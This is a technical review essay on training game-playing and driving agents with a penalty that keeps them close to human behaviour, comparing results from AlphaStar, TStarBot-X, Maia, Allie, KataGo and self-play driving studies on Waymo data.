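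The ablation is good evidence that human data helped with exploration. The difference of nearly 1,400 points between the first and last rows is too large to be explained by the conversion formula or ordinary variation between runs. The smaller differences are less certain, since each version has only one reported rating. The test opponents came from the league or from training on selected human strategies, so all of them had started from human play. This may have favored agents that had learned from human play.

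The ablation can't show how an agent without human data would do after much longer training. DeepMind's system processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, so 10 billion steps took a little over two days. AlphaStar's final agents trained for 44 days, about 19 times as long. An agent that starts without human data could learn slowly at first and later overtake one that stays close to human play. In Go, AlphaGo Zero used no human games and became much stronger than the first AlphaGo, which started from them. However, Go games are far shorter, and a Go program can look ahead using the exact rules.

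When DeepMind announced its final results in the post *AlphaStar* (October 2019), it put the chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge at almost zero, even with a strong league. The ablation did not test this claim, because it had no exploiters and stopped early. It also did not include other ways to help an agent explore, such as starting with easier versions of the game or rewarding intermediate goals.

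### Matches on the public ladder

DeepMind then entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which matches players of similar strength. It gives each player a Match Making Rating, or MMR, which is similar to Elo but on a different scale. AlphaStar played under anonymous account names against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. It saw the map through a movable camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played these games without a z to guide its strategy.

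| Race | Supervised agent | Final agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 2,668 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 2,101 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 2,291 |

The supervised agents averaged a rating of 3,699, better than 84% of players. The final agents were rated above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server, and all reached Grandmaster, the game's highest rank. Imitation alone therefore produced agents that played like decent amateurs, and league training raised them to near professional level.

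Each final agent played only 30 games. If its opponents were about as strong as the agent, chance would typically shift its rating by about 130 points. That is enough to make the order of Protoss and Terran uncertain, but too small to explain the gains of more than 2,000 points.

A greater limitation is that opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that the matches do not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly. They stopped an earlier test midway through training because the agent's anonymity had been compromised after 50 games. The professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, quoted in DeepMind's October post, said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. A player who met the same agent many times might find a plan that beats it reliably.

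The ladder results also don't show how much the anchor contributed to the agents' final strength, because every agent DeepMind tested there had trained with it. The ablation is the only direct comparison, and it ended long before the agents reached this level.

### Did AlphaStar find new strategies?

AlphaStar's strategies changed a great deal during training. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019), a post about a preliminary Protoss-only version, reported that agents first favored rushes, risky all-out attacks early in the game. Later agents gave these up. Some strengthened their economy by adding more workers to a base than usual, and others sacrificed two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers. The mix of units kept changing over the 14 days of training. The final version's main agents also changed their mix over 44 days, while the exploiters tried new combinations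 more quickly.

These changes show that the agents moved away from their starting point, but not that they found strategies new to people. Human players also use rushes and later learn to defend against them. Showing that the strategies were new would require comparing them with the human replays, and DeepMind reports no such comparison in either post.

The other evidence comes from professional players. TLO lost 5–0 to the preliminary version and said it had used strategies he hadn't thought of. MaNa also lost 5–0, but was struck by its "very human style of gameplay". After the final version appeared, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer called its play "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how much of the game professionals had explored.

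Experts are well placed to recognize an unfamiliar plan, and their comments make it unlikely that AlphaStar merely copied common human strategies. But all three had advised DeepMind, TLO is a co-author of the paper, and DeepMind chose which comments to publish. Their impressions also can't show which parts of the play were effective, because an agent with excellent control of its units can win with a strange plan that would fail if a person tried it.

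Han and colleagues counted the units that AlphaStar's Zerg agent built in replays of its ladder games. Against other Zerg players, its only fighting units were Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens. It built a few other types against Terran and Protoss. They caution that these games may not reflect everything the agent learned. Still, training with a summary of human strategies did not guarantee that the finished agent would use a wide range of strategies.

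Human data may have kept AlphaStar from using abilities that people lack. Its interface let it select any set of units anywhere on the map and target places outside the camera view more precisely than a person could. Vinyals and colleagues observe that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they attribute this to the influence of the human data. DeepMind gives a similar explanation for why the preliminary version averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa.

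DeepMind wanted the agent to restrain its play here because it was trying to make the matches fair. The same influence from human data could also suppress a very good plan that no human had tried. Nobody knows whether it did so in AlphaStar, because measuring the effect would require a strong agent trained without human games, and the one in the ablation was weaker than the Very Easy bot.

### Human data with less computing power

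Han and colleagues at Tencent repeated much of AlphaStar's training with far fewer resources. Their agent, TStarBot-X, played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. They trained it on 144 graphics processors, and its league generated new games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate.

Han and colleagues first cloned human play from 309,571 replays. Simple imitation produced an agent that beat the Elite bot in 68% of games. Players spend much of their time on routine commands and rarely make crucial upgrades. The researchers therefore gave routine commands less weight in training and rare actions up to ten times as much. This raised the win rate to 85%, and further training on games by stronger players raised it to 90%. The policy that later served as the anchor therefore did not simply copy how often people take each action.

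Han and colleagues then set up a league like AlphaStar's, with seeding, a penalty for departing from the supervised policy, z, and exploiters that restarted from human play. The agents grew stronger, but in several attempts the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, a rush with Zerglings or a push with Roaches. They suspect that the agents did not explore enough. AlphaStar's ways of using human data were therefore not enough on their own to preserve a variety of strategies. They may also need very large amounts of practice, or training with all three races at once.

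To restore variety, Han and colleagues made six versions of the supervised policy, each trained further on replays that featured a certain unit or strategy. One specialized in Mutalisks, for example, and another in attacking early with workers. Exploiters that started from these versions used a much wider range of units, and the main agent became stronger by training against them.

The researchers also wrote a few rules into the training, such as building a Hydralisk Den after seeing enemy aircraft. In critical situations, a KL penalty pushed the main agent towards the action the rule prescribed. The finished agent answered Mutalisks with many Hydralisks, but it may not have discovered this counter on its own, because training had steered it towards the rules' actions.

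Another problem was that Tencent's anchor was weak. AlphaStar's supervised policy had reached Diamond, two leagues below Grandmaster, while Tencent's smaller network lost some games to players in Platinum, one league below Diamond. Han and colleagues argue that holding the main agent close to such a weak policy slowed its improvement. The formula for the penalized policy predicts this, because a good action that the anchor rarely takes must earn much more reward before the agent adopts it.

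To solve this, Han and colleagues added a second, moving anchor. During the first four minutes of each game, it penalized the agent for departing from a version of itself saved about 12 hours earlier. This let the permitted region shift as the agent improved. They used the moving anchor for the last 15 of 57 days, and progress sped up markedly. In separate one-week runs, the league with the moving anchor also did much better than the same league without it.

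These results suggest that a designer with a poor model of human play can gain by using a moving anchor. They do not measure how much the original anchor reduces the agent's strength, because no run removed only the fixed penalty. According to the published formula, the moving anchor was added to that penalty rather than replacing it.

TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four strong human players, beating two from the Master league 11–0 and 13–0 and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. The conditions favored it somewhat, because it did not have to move a camera and both Master players specialized in other races. One of the Grandmasters praised the variety of its strategies, while the one who won a game found it bad at multitasking.

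A still smaller project helps show how hard it is to judge novelty from a few runs. For his 2021 bachelor's thesis, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, Michał Opanowicz trained Protoss agents on a single computer. They first learned from about 18,000 replays and then practised against the game's built-in bots, with no self-play. Opanowicz found the strategy of the version without a KL penalty the most unusual. That version built several Gateways (the basic Protoss military buildings), produced about ten Zealots (the basic fighters) and attacked in waves as early as possible.

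This was a rush, a type of attack that human players know well. Opanowicz's other two agents played differently, building more bases and adding aircraft. Human data still influenced the rushing agent, because it kept training to predict human actions during reinforcement learning. The agents also had different practice opponents, as the rushing agent's best version trained only against the Easy Zerg bot, while the others faced a mixture of Easy and Medium bots.

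The results below are averages over 100 games against each of the three races.

| Agent | Wins against Medium bots | Wins against Hard bots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 20% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty | 50% | 15% |
| With a KL penalty, first version | 56% | 9% |
| With a KL penalty, second version | 64% | 4% |

Of the three agents trained with reinforcement learning, the one without the penalty did worst against the Medium bots and best against the Hard ones. Its results also depended heavily on the opponent's race, as it won 83% of its games against Medium Terran bots but only 21% against Medium Protoss bots. A narrow strategy could explain this pattern even if the penalty had no effect on overall strength.

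### Agents trained without human games

Nobody appears to have repeated AlphaStar's comparison at full scale. *Two-Bridge* (2026) tested three standard reinforcement learning methods on a small StarCraft II task in which agents could either fight or travel to a goal. The agents trained from scratch for 10 million steps on ordinary hardware. Their performance stayed low in most versions of the task and improved clearly only where the goal was nearby. This again shows that a distant reward slows learning, but 10 million steps is a thousandth of the training in AlphaStar's ablation.

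A simpler strategy game provides better evidence that human data can be unnecessary. In generals.io, players expand across a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, which is hidden at first. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent from random play, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. On full-sized maps, the bases are at least 17 steps apart and a random agent almost never captures one, so the researchers started with bases two to six steps apart and moved them farther apart as the agent improved.

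After seven days of training on four GPUs, the generals.io agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent by two of the same researchers used behaviour cloning and extra rewards, and only reached the top 25 of the public rankings. The result shows that easier starting positions can replace human games as a way to get exploration going. It doesn't show that human data held the earlier agent back, because the new training system differed in other ways too. But generals.io has no long chain of buildings and technologies, and even its largest map offers fewer than 5,000 choices per turn, compared with 10²⁶ for AlphaStar.

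OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, is the main example of success without human games in a game close to StarCraft II in complexity. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it defeated a team of professionals and 99.4% of the people it played online. As Straka and colleagues point out, it learned through self-play and games against its past versions, with frequent rewards that its designers had chosen by hand. These rewards were for intermediate achievements that the designers considered worth pursuing, so human knowledge still guided its exploration. OpenAI also simplified some of the rules, limited the choice of characters and scripted parts of the play. Its success makes it less likely that complex real-time games always require recorded human play, but it does not show that AlphaStar could have succeeded with only a reward for winning.

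In a more recent approach, a language model writes a program that plays the game. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II and access to the game, but no replays or sample programs. The agents wrote controllers, tested them and revised them. Three programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the strongest built-in bot, which has unfair advantages. Language models still learn from human writing, however, which may well include advice on StarCraft.

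*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models one hour to write a bot for the original StarCraft, then tested the bots against three of the best bots written by people, rather than against human players. GPT-6 Astra's bots did best among the models but won only 7% of those games.

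## Recorded games: strength and human likeness in chess and Go

The StarCraft II projects mostly measured strength. In chess and Go, researchers can also measure how closely a program plays like a person, because archives hold millions of games with every move recorded. Most of the programs below start with a network that imitates people and add a search that looks ahead for better moves, and they do not learn by self-play.

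### Predicting a person's next move

To measure human likeness, researchers give the program each position from human games it did not see in training and count how often its top choice is the move the person played. They call this share the move-matching accuracy. They measure strength separately, by having programs play games.

Maia is a family of chess networks trained to imitate players on the website Lichess. Maia Chess' *maia v1* describes nine test sets, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions each. The sets exclude moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, when players may be moving at random. Jacob and colleagues apply the same cutoff and skip the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart.

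A model can't predict every human move, because players differ and, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, even a single player won't always choose the same move in the same position. Predicting 55% of moves can therefore be very good, especially in Go, where a typical position has about 300 legal moves.

Programs that learned by self-play match human moves much less often than programs trained to imitate people. Jacob and colleagues tested three networks of KataGo, a leading Go program, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level. They matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of human moves, while a network that imitated professionals matched 57.8%. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) found similar disagreement in middle-game positions from strong amateurs' games, where the player chose KataGo's preferred move only 39.5% of the time.

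When accuracy is measured, any move that differs from the human player's counts as an error, whether it is better or worse. A program therefore loses accuracy when it finds better moves than people do, and a program that scores well can still be weak if it blunders in the positions where it differs from them.

### Why imitators are weaker than the people they copy

The strongest original Maia chess model learned from the games of players rated 1900 to 1999, but Jacob and colleagues rate it hundreds of points below them. It plays as well as they do only in "bullet" games, where people have almost no time to think. In Go, networks that learned from the games of top experts have reached only a middling expert level on public servers.

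A network trained to copy human moves avoids some of the players' mistakes. If players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a position may still be a good one, and a network that picks it can outplay the individuals it learned from. This probably explains why the weakest Maia models seem stronger than the players they imitate. But the difference in strength between one Maia model and the next is much smaller than the difference between the groups of players they were trained on.

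The likely reason is that the network doesn't calculate ahead. A strong player who sees a tempting capture works through the replies and may reject it. The record shows only the move the player chose, and the network has to predict it from the position in a single pass, without trying out replies. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, the release notes for a network that imitates people, compares the network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where reading is the Go term for calculating ahead.

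Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested this explanation directly. His program takes the 16 moves to which Maia-3, the newest Maia model, gives the highest probabilities, and adjusts those probabilities. Carlson trained two versions on the same data and gave only one the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves. The evaluations reduced the prediction error by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% for those above 3000. They helped most where the most probable move according to Maia-3 was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided.

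People who secretly use engines could produce the same pattern. Before Carlson filtered the data, 76–98% of the moves in his samples from accounts rated above 3000 came from bots or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, and some cheats may have escaped the filter. Cheating is a less likely explanation for his Go results. Engine evaluations made almost no difference for amateurs but reduced the error for professionals by about 2%, both in games from 2014–15, when Go engines were still weaker than top professionals, and in games from 2025.

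### How search can stay close to human play

Jacob and colleagues added Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo Zero also used, to networks trained on human games. The program builds a tree of possible continuations, one playout at a time. Each playout starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. A value network estimates who will win from there, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the program updates the average value of every move along the path. After a fixed number of playouts, it favours the move it has visited most.

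At each position in the tree, the playout follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c_puct · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, n(a) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position. The prior τ(a) is the probability that a policy network gives the move. In AlphaGo Zero, the prior and the value network came from self-play, while Jacob and colleagues used networks trained on human games for both.

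The second term is a bonus for moves that people often play but the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, so a popular move that keeps leading to bad positions gradually loses out to better ones. The constant c_puct scales the bonus.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that this rule approximately solves a problem with a KL penalty. The shares of visits that the moves receive come close to the policy π that maximizes

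Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(τ || π), with λ = c_puct · √N / (|A| + N),

where |A| is the number of legal moves. If τ comes from human games, it is an anchor policy, and c_puct controls the anchor weight. Jacob and colleagues drop |A| from the formula because it distorts the result for short searches. They ran 50 playouts per move, one of which evaluates the current position itself, so N is 49 and λ is c_puct/7.

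Suppose people choose move A 70% of the time and move B 30%, and B is better. Under the formula, B overtakes A once its value exceeds A's by 2λ · (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.8λ. If we ignore draws, B's chance of winning must exceed A's by 57 percentage points at a c_puct of 10, 11 points at 2, and 3 points at 0.5.

The anchor also weakens as the search gets longer. With 100 times as many visits and the same c_puct, λ falls to a tenth. A setting that keeps a short search close to human play may therefore have little effect in a long one.

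### Results at different anchor weights

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used the existing Maia networks. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. At each setting, the program with search played 1,000 games against the same network without it. The table shows the results for the strongest Maia model, tested on players of its own level, and for the Go network.

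| c_puct | Approximate λ | Chess: accuracy | Chess: wins against imitation | Go: accuracy | Go: wins against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | | 53.2% | | 57.8% | |
| 10 | 1.43 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

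Lowering c_puct to 2 weakens the anchor and makes the program both stronger and better at predicting human moves. Below 2, the program keeps getting stronger, but its predictions get worse. At 1, it wins over 90% of games and still predicts human moves better than plain imitation does. At 0.5, its accuracy falls below that of the network it started from.

Most of the strength comes before the trade-off between strength and accuracy begins. By the usual chess rating formula, winning 88% of games equals a lead of about 350 points. Lowering c_puct from 2 to 0.5 adds roughly another 145 points but reduces accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. The accuracy figures have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so this drop is real, although the difference between some neighbouring rows in Go could be chance.

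For weaker players, the trade-off starts earlier. When Jacob and colleagues predicted the moves of players rated 1100, search raised accuracy only from 51.1% to 51.3% at a c_puct of 5, and lowered it to 50.8% at a c_puct of 2. This fits the idea that weaker players calculate less. Search also helped less when players had less time. For players rated 1900, it added 0.8 points of accuracy in three-minute games and 1.7 points in ten-minute games.

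These results also help explain an earlier finding by Maia's developers that adding tree search with a standard engine's settings made Maia's predictions much worse. Jacob and colleagues used the same kind of search with different settings, and it improved their predictions.

Avoiding random blunders explains at most part of the strength gain from search. In the games above, both programs picked moves at random according to their probabilities, so either could occasionally blunder. When Jacob and colleagues made both programs stick much more closely to their most probable moves, the version with search still won 86.1% of the chess games at a c_puct of 2.

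### Games against people

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested a new program, Allie, against people, which Jacob and colleagues had not done with their earlier programs. Allie learned from 91 million Lichess games to predict a player's next move, the time the player would spend on it, and the result of the game. It then used these predictions in a tree search. One version ran 50 playouts for every move. Another ran 50 on average, but ran more in positions where it predicted that people would think longer.

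Several versions of Allie and the original Maia models played a total of 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people. The table gives each program's performance rating, which is the rating a player with the same results would have earned.

| Program | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with 50 playouts per move | 1180 | 2318 |
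| Allie with adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 |

Against the strongest players, adaptive search raised Allie's performance by almost 400 rating points, while its accuracy at predicting human moves in recorded games rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Without search, Allie reached a rating of only 2260 when it always played the most likely move. This supports the view that models trained to imitate human players mainly lack the ability to calculate ahead.

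Several players said in a survey that Allie felt like a human opponent, though others complained of blunders late in the game. The players knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced their impressions.

### Better imitation since 2022

Accuracy has since risen mainly because the imitation networks improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several programs on the same 884,049 positions from games by players of many strengths.

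| Program | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Maia, using the model closest to each player's rating | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1% |

Jacob and colleagues reported 54.3% on a different and narrower set of positions, so their result does not belong in this ranking. Within this test, better networks raised the score by 5.5 points from the original Maia to Maia-3, while search raised Allie's score by 0.2 points.

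Part of the improvement comes from giving the network more than the current position. People follow plans, and their previous moves give clues to those plans. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when Maia-3 received the seven previous positions, and that adding more made no difference. In a separate test, *Otter* (2026) scored 47.6% from the position alone and 55.2% with the full model, which also uses the game's history and time information.

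Search still helps predict the best players' moves. In fast games by people rated above 3000, Carlson's program raised Maia-3's accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. But the program uses engine evaluations to predict a person's move, and Carlson did not design it to play as strongly as possible.

### The cost compared with an unrestricted engine

The win rates against imitation do not show how much the human anchor weakens the program. Lowering c_puct to almost zero would not show this either, because the program would still evaluate positions with a value network trained on human games.

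Jacob and colleagues did not measure the loss of novelty either, but the search formula suggests that it could be large. At a c_puct of 2, a move that people play once in 1,000 cases gets a bonus of at most 2 × 0.001 × 7, or 0.014. A move that people choose 60% of the time still has a bonus of 0.27 after 30 visits. The program scores an untried move as the average of those it has tried, so it will almost never examine the rare move within 50 playouts, even if that move wins by force. Lowering c_puct shrinks both bonuses by the same proportion, so it does not solve this problem, but a longer search or a different prior could.

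KataGo has a human-trained network, dated July 2024 in its *Extra Networks*, that can predict the moves of players of different ranks and of professionals from different years. Users can run it alongside the main engine, whose networks learned by self-play, to combine human style with much stronger play. The release notes for a later version, KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes*, describe one such setting as very strong, "possibly mildly-superhuman", with a noticeable bias towards human style. This is a developer's description, not a measured result, but it suggests that a program can keep some human habits while playing at least as well as the best people.

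## Recorded traffic: self-play driving agents anchored to human drivers

Unlike chess and Go, driving combines private goals with shared conventions. Each driver wants to reach a destination, but all drivers want to avoid collisions, so they rely on conventions about which side to keep to, who goes first at a junction and how much room to leave. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) therefore describes driving as probably general-sum, meaning that one driver's gain need not be another's loss.

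Self-play can settle who goes first in a way that works but that no human driver would expect. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained agents without human data on a map of Tartu, Estonia, then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the lines from the agents changed the outcome only once, so the agents were using something else to decide who goes first. If an agent pulled out of a side road in front of a human driver who expected priority, the two might well crash.

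### Testing an agent in recorded traffic

Researchers can't safely put half-trained agents among real drivers, so they use recordings of traffic. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains about 500,000 nine-second training scenes, which the self-driving car company Waymo recorded with sensors on its vehicles. Each scene includes a map and the movements of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

In a replay test, the agent takes over one vehicle at its recorded starting point and has to reach that vehicle's last recorded position, while everyone else moves exactly as recorded. In a self-play test, copies of the agent control all the vehicles, with the same map, starting points and destinations. A higher collision rate in replay therefore suggests that the agent depends on others driving the way it does.

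Some collisions in replay are unavoidable, because a recorded car will drive into the back of an agent that has stopped in its path. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore also report at-fault collisions. They count a collision as the agent's fault only if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards it.

### Human-regularised PPO

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) trains driving agents with the penalty for departing from human play. It adds the penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

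Cornelisse and Vinitsky cloned 30 minutes of human driving from 200 scenes and froze the result as the anchor policy. During self-play, an agent's only reward was +1 for reaching its destination. The simulator removed any vehicle that crashed or left the road, so that vehicle could no longer earn the reward. The training objective weighted ordinary PPO by 1 − λ and the penalty, KL(τ || π), by λ. They tried nine values of λ and got the best results with 0.06.

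The table shows how the agents did on 10,000 new scenes. Two of them trained by controlling a single vehicle among vehicles replayed from recordings, instead of by self-play.

| Agent | Collisions with copies | Collisions in replay | Reached destination in replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play, no anchor | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
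| Trained in replay, no anchor | 13.2% | 19.5% | 71.7% |
| Trained in replay with anchor | 10.3% | 11.4% | 72.7% |

Without an anchor, the self-play agent collided three times as often among recorded drivers as among copies of itself. The anchor cut its collisions among recorded drivers by almost half. The cloned policy collided about as rarely as the anchored agent but reached its destination much less often.

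An agent trained in replay is a best response to a human model, which in this case is the recordings. Cornelisse and Vinitsky conclude that self-play is the better way to train, and agents trained that way do reach their destinations more often. However, agents trained in replay collide with the recorded drivers less often, with or without an anchor.

The overall figures understate the anchor's effect on coordination because 73% of the vehicles in the training scenes never crossed another's path. Among those that did, the agent without an anchor collided in 40–65% of cases. The anchored agent's collision rate stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of its rate when driving among copies of itself.

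When Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained each version with ten random seeds on 50 scenes, the anchored agents did slightly worse among copies than the unanchored ones. They collided in 5.0% of cases, compared with 3.3% without the anchor, and reached their destinations in 91.1%, compared with 93.6%. This differs from the table, where the anchor appears to help even among copies. All the agents were still improving when training stopped after 140 million steps, which took five days on the simulator of the time.

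### SPACeR: a larger model of traffic as the anchor

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small clone with a model trained on the whole Waymo dataset. This model predicts each road user's next short movement from a list of 200 typical movements, much as a language model predicts the next word. It receives information about the whole scene, while the agents receive only what is within 50 metres of them. After training, the agents run without the large model. They have about a fiftieth as many parameters as it does and simulate traffic roughly ten times as fast.

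Chang and colleagues used the penalty KL(π || τ), the opposite order to Cornelisse and Vinitsky's. They also tried a reward of ln τ(a) for each action, which is higher for actions that the large model considers likely. The two are closely related, because the average reward is

Σ π(a) · ln τ(a) = −KL(π || τ) − H(π),

where H(π) = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a) is the entropy, a measure of how varied the agent's choices are. The reward therefore has the same effect as the penalty, plus a pressure to always choose the same action.

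Chang and colleagues compared the two using the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Agents simulate each scene 32 times, and the score measures how probable the recorded speeds, distances and road positions are, given the simulated ones. Agents trained only to complete the task scored 0.70. Adding the reward for likely actions gave 0.69, while adding the KL penalty instead gave 0.73. With the reward, the agents' entropy fell during training, as the formula predicts.

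In the main comparison, self-play without an anchor scored 0.710 and Chang and colleagues' version of human-regularised PPO scored 0.716. SPACeR scored 0.741, and the large model that served as its anchor scored 0.766. The small gain from human-regularised PPO may be partly due to a weak penalty, since Chang and colleagues set the penalty weight to 0.01 after larger values made training unstable.

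The anchor didn't have to be very good. When it was a much smaller traffic model that scored 0.636, the finished agents still scored 0.732. The agents can correct some of the anchor's mistakes because they experience the consequences in self-play.

A high realism score doesn't guarantee good driving. Chang and colleagues show a scene in which the human turned into a car park and the agent drove straight on. The agent stayed on the road but got a low score for its use of the map. In another scene, sensor errors made two recorded cars appear to collide, so agents that avoided the collision lost points.

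In SPACeR's main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during training. Cornelisse and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the anchor and how much from training among recorded people.

### Spiced self-play: how little human driving is enough?

In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues again used a small cloned anchor and varied the amount of human driving data used to train it. They named the method spiced self-play because a little human data changes the result, as a pinch of spice changes a dish.

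They trained anchors on about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving (67 to 12,000 scenes). From each scene they took only the path of Waymo's own car, which an expert was driving by hand. The recordings contain positions rather than actions, so the researchers calculated how far the car moved and turned in each tenth of a second. They rounded each result to the nearest action available to the agent, then trained a network to predict these actions.

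They then froze the anchor and trained a new network by self-play, starting from random parameters, so the human data had no influence through seeding. Agents earned +1 for reaching their destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The penalty was KL(τ || π) with a fixed weight of 0.075. This form of penalty mainly discourages an agent from dropping human actions. Each agent trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. With a faster simulator, this took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

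A comparison agent used the same network, reward and number of training steps, but no penalty. It still used some human data, because its starting positions and destinations came from real traffic.

The table gives the results on 10,000 new scenes. A success means reaching the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving behind the anchor | Collisions with copies | All collisions in replay | At-fault collisions in replay | Off-road in replay | Successes in replay |
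|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

At-fault collisions fell by two thirds when the agents were anchored to 30 minutes of human driving. Adding another 29.5 hours had no clear effect on at-fault collisions. The agents also collided less often with copies of themselves, so by that measure anchoring did not make them weaker.

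The success rate, however, was practically the same with no human data and with 30 minutes of it, because the anchored agent left the road more than twice as often. Part of this increase may come from how the researchers processed the recordings. When they replayed the human drivers' actions after rounding, the car left the road in 1.2% of scenes, about as often as the anchored agents did. An agent that copies those actions would also copy some of these errors.

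The anchor also increased collisions that didn't count as the agent's fault. Subtracting the at-fault collision rate from the total gives 0.6% without an anchor, 2.5% with 10 minutes of data and 1.3% with 30 minutes. This is why the 10-minute anchor raised total collisions even though it reduced at-fault ones. Recorded cars can't brake for a slower vehicle ahead, so some of these collisions may be an artefact of replay. But under the rule for assigning blame, an agent that stopped for no good reason and got hit from behind would also not be at fault.

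The at-fault collisions that remained were less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each impact changed the velocity of the agent's car. With the anchor, the largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The change exceeded 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, in 23.3% of collisions without the anchor and 2.0% with it. The 2.0% may represent a single crash. The percentages don't match whole numbers of the 213 and 62 collisions the paper lists, but they would fit 20 out of 86 and 1 out of 51.

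The realism score rose from 0.680 without an anchor to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data, and more data didn't raise it further. SMART, an imitation model trained on the full 52-day dataset, imitated recorded drivers more closely, scoring 0.755, but did not drive competently. It succeeded in only 65.4% of replay scenes and had at-fault collisions in 1.6%. When SMART controlled every vehicle, 6.1% of them collided.

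### The cost in speed

Anchored agents drive more slowly. Their episodes lasted 64 steps on average, or 6.4 seconds, compared with 38 steps without the anchor.

The anchored agent's later arrival earns it less under the training objective. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and here each step of delay multiplied the value of arriving by 0.99. Arriving after 38 steps is therefore worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53, so the anchored agent loses almost a quarter of the value. But discounting is a technical device, and passengers may not want to save 2.6 seconds by racing through traffic. The reward includes no speed limit, and the simulator lets a car travel at up to 126 kilometres per hour.

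Slowing down is an intended result if the aim is to drive as people do. Without the anchor, the agent was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human driver along the route. The anchor reduced this to 5.6 metres. It also halved the sideways distance from the human's path, most of which came from swerving around recorded cars. In the videos, anchored agents leave larger gaps, cut in less and give way at junctions. Nearly all agents of both kinds completed their routes, so most of the lost speed is better seen as a correction to an incomplete reward than as a loss of skill.

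The experiment can't show whether the unanchored agent's speed comes entirely from haste. A fast driver might also spot safe gaps that people miss, and the anchoring penalty would discourage using them. To separate that skill from haste, researchers would have to give both agents a reward that accounts for speed limits and comfort. Changing the reward can also reduce haste. Chang and colleagues found that anchored agents no longer needed a reward for reaching their destination, and that removing it made their driving more realistic.

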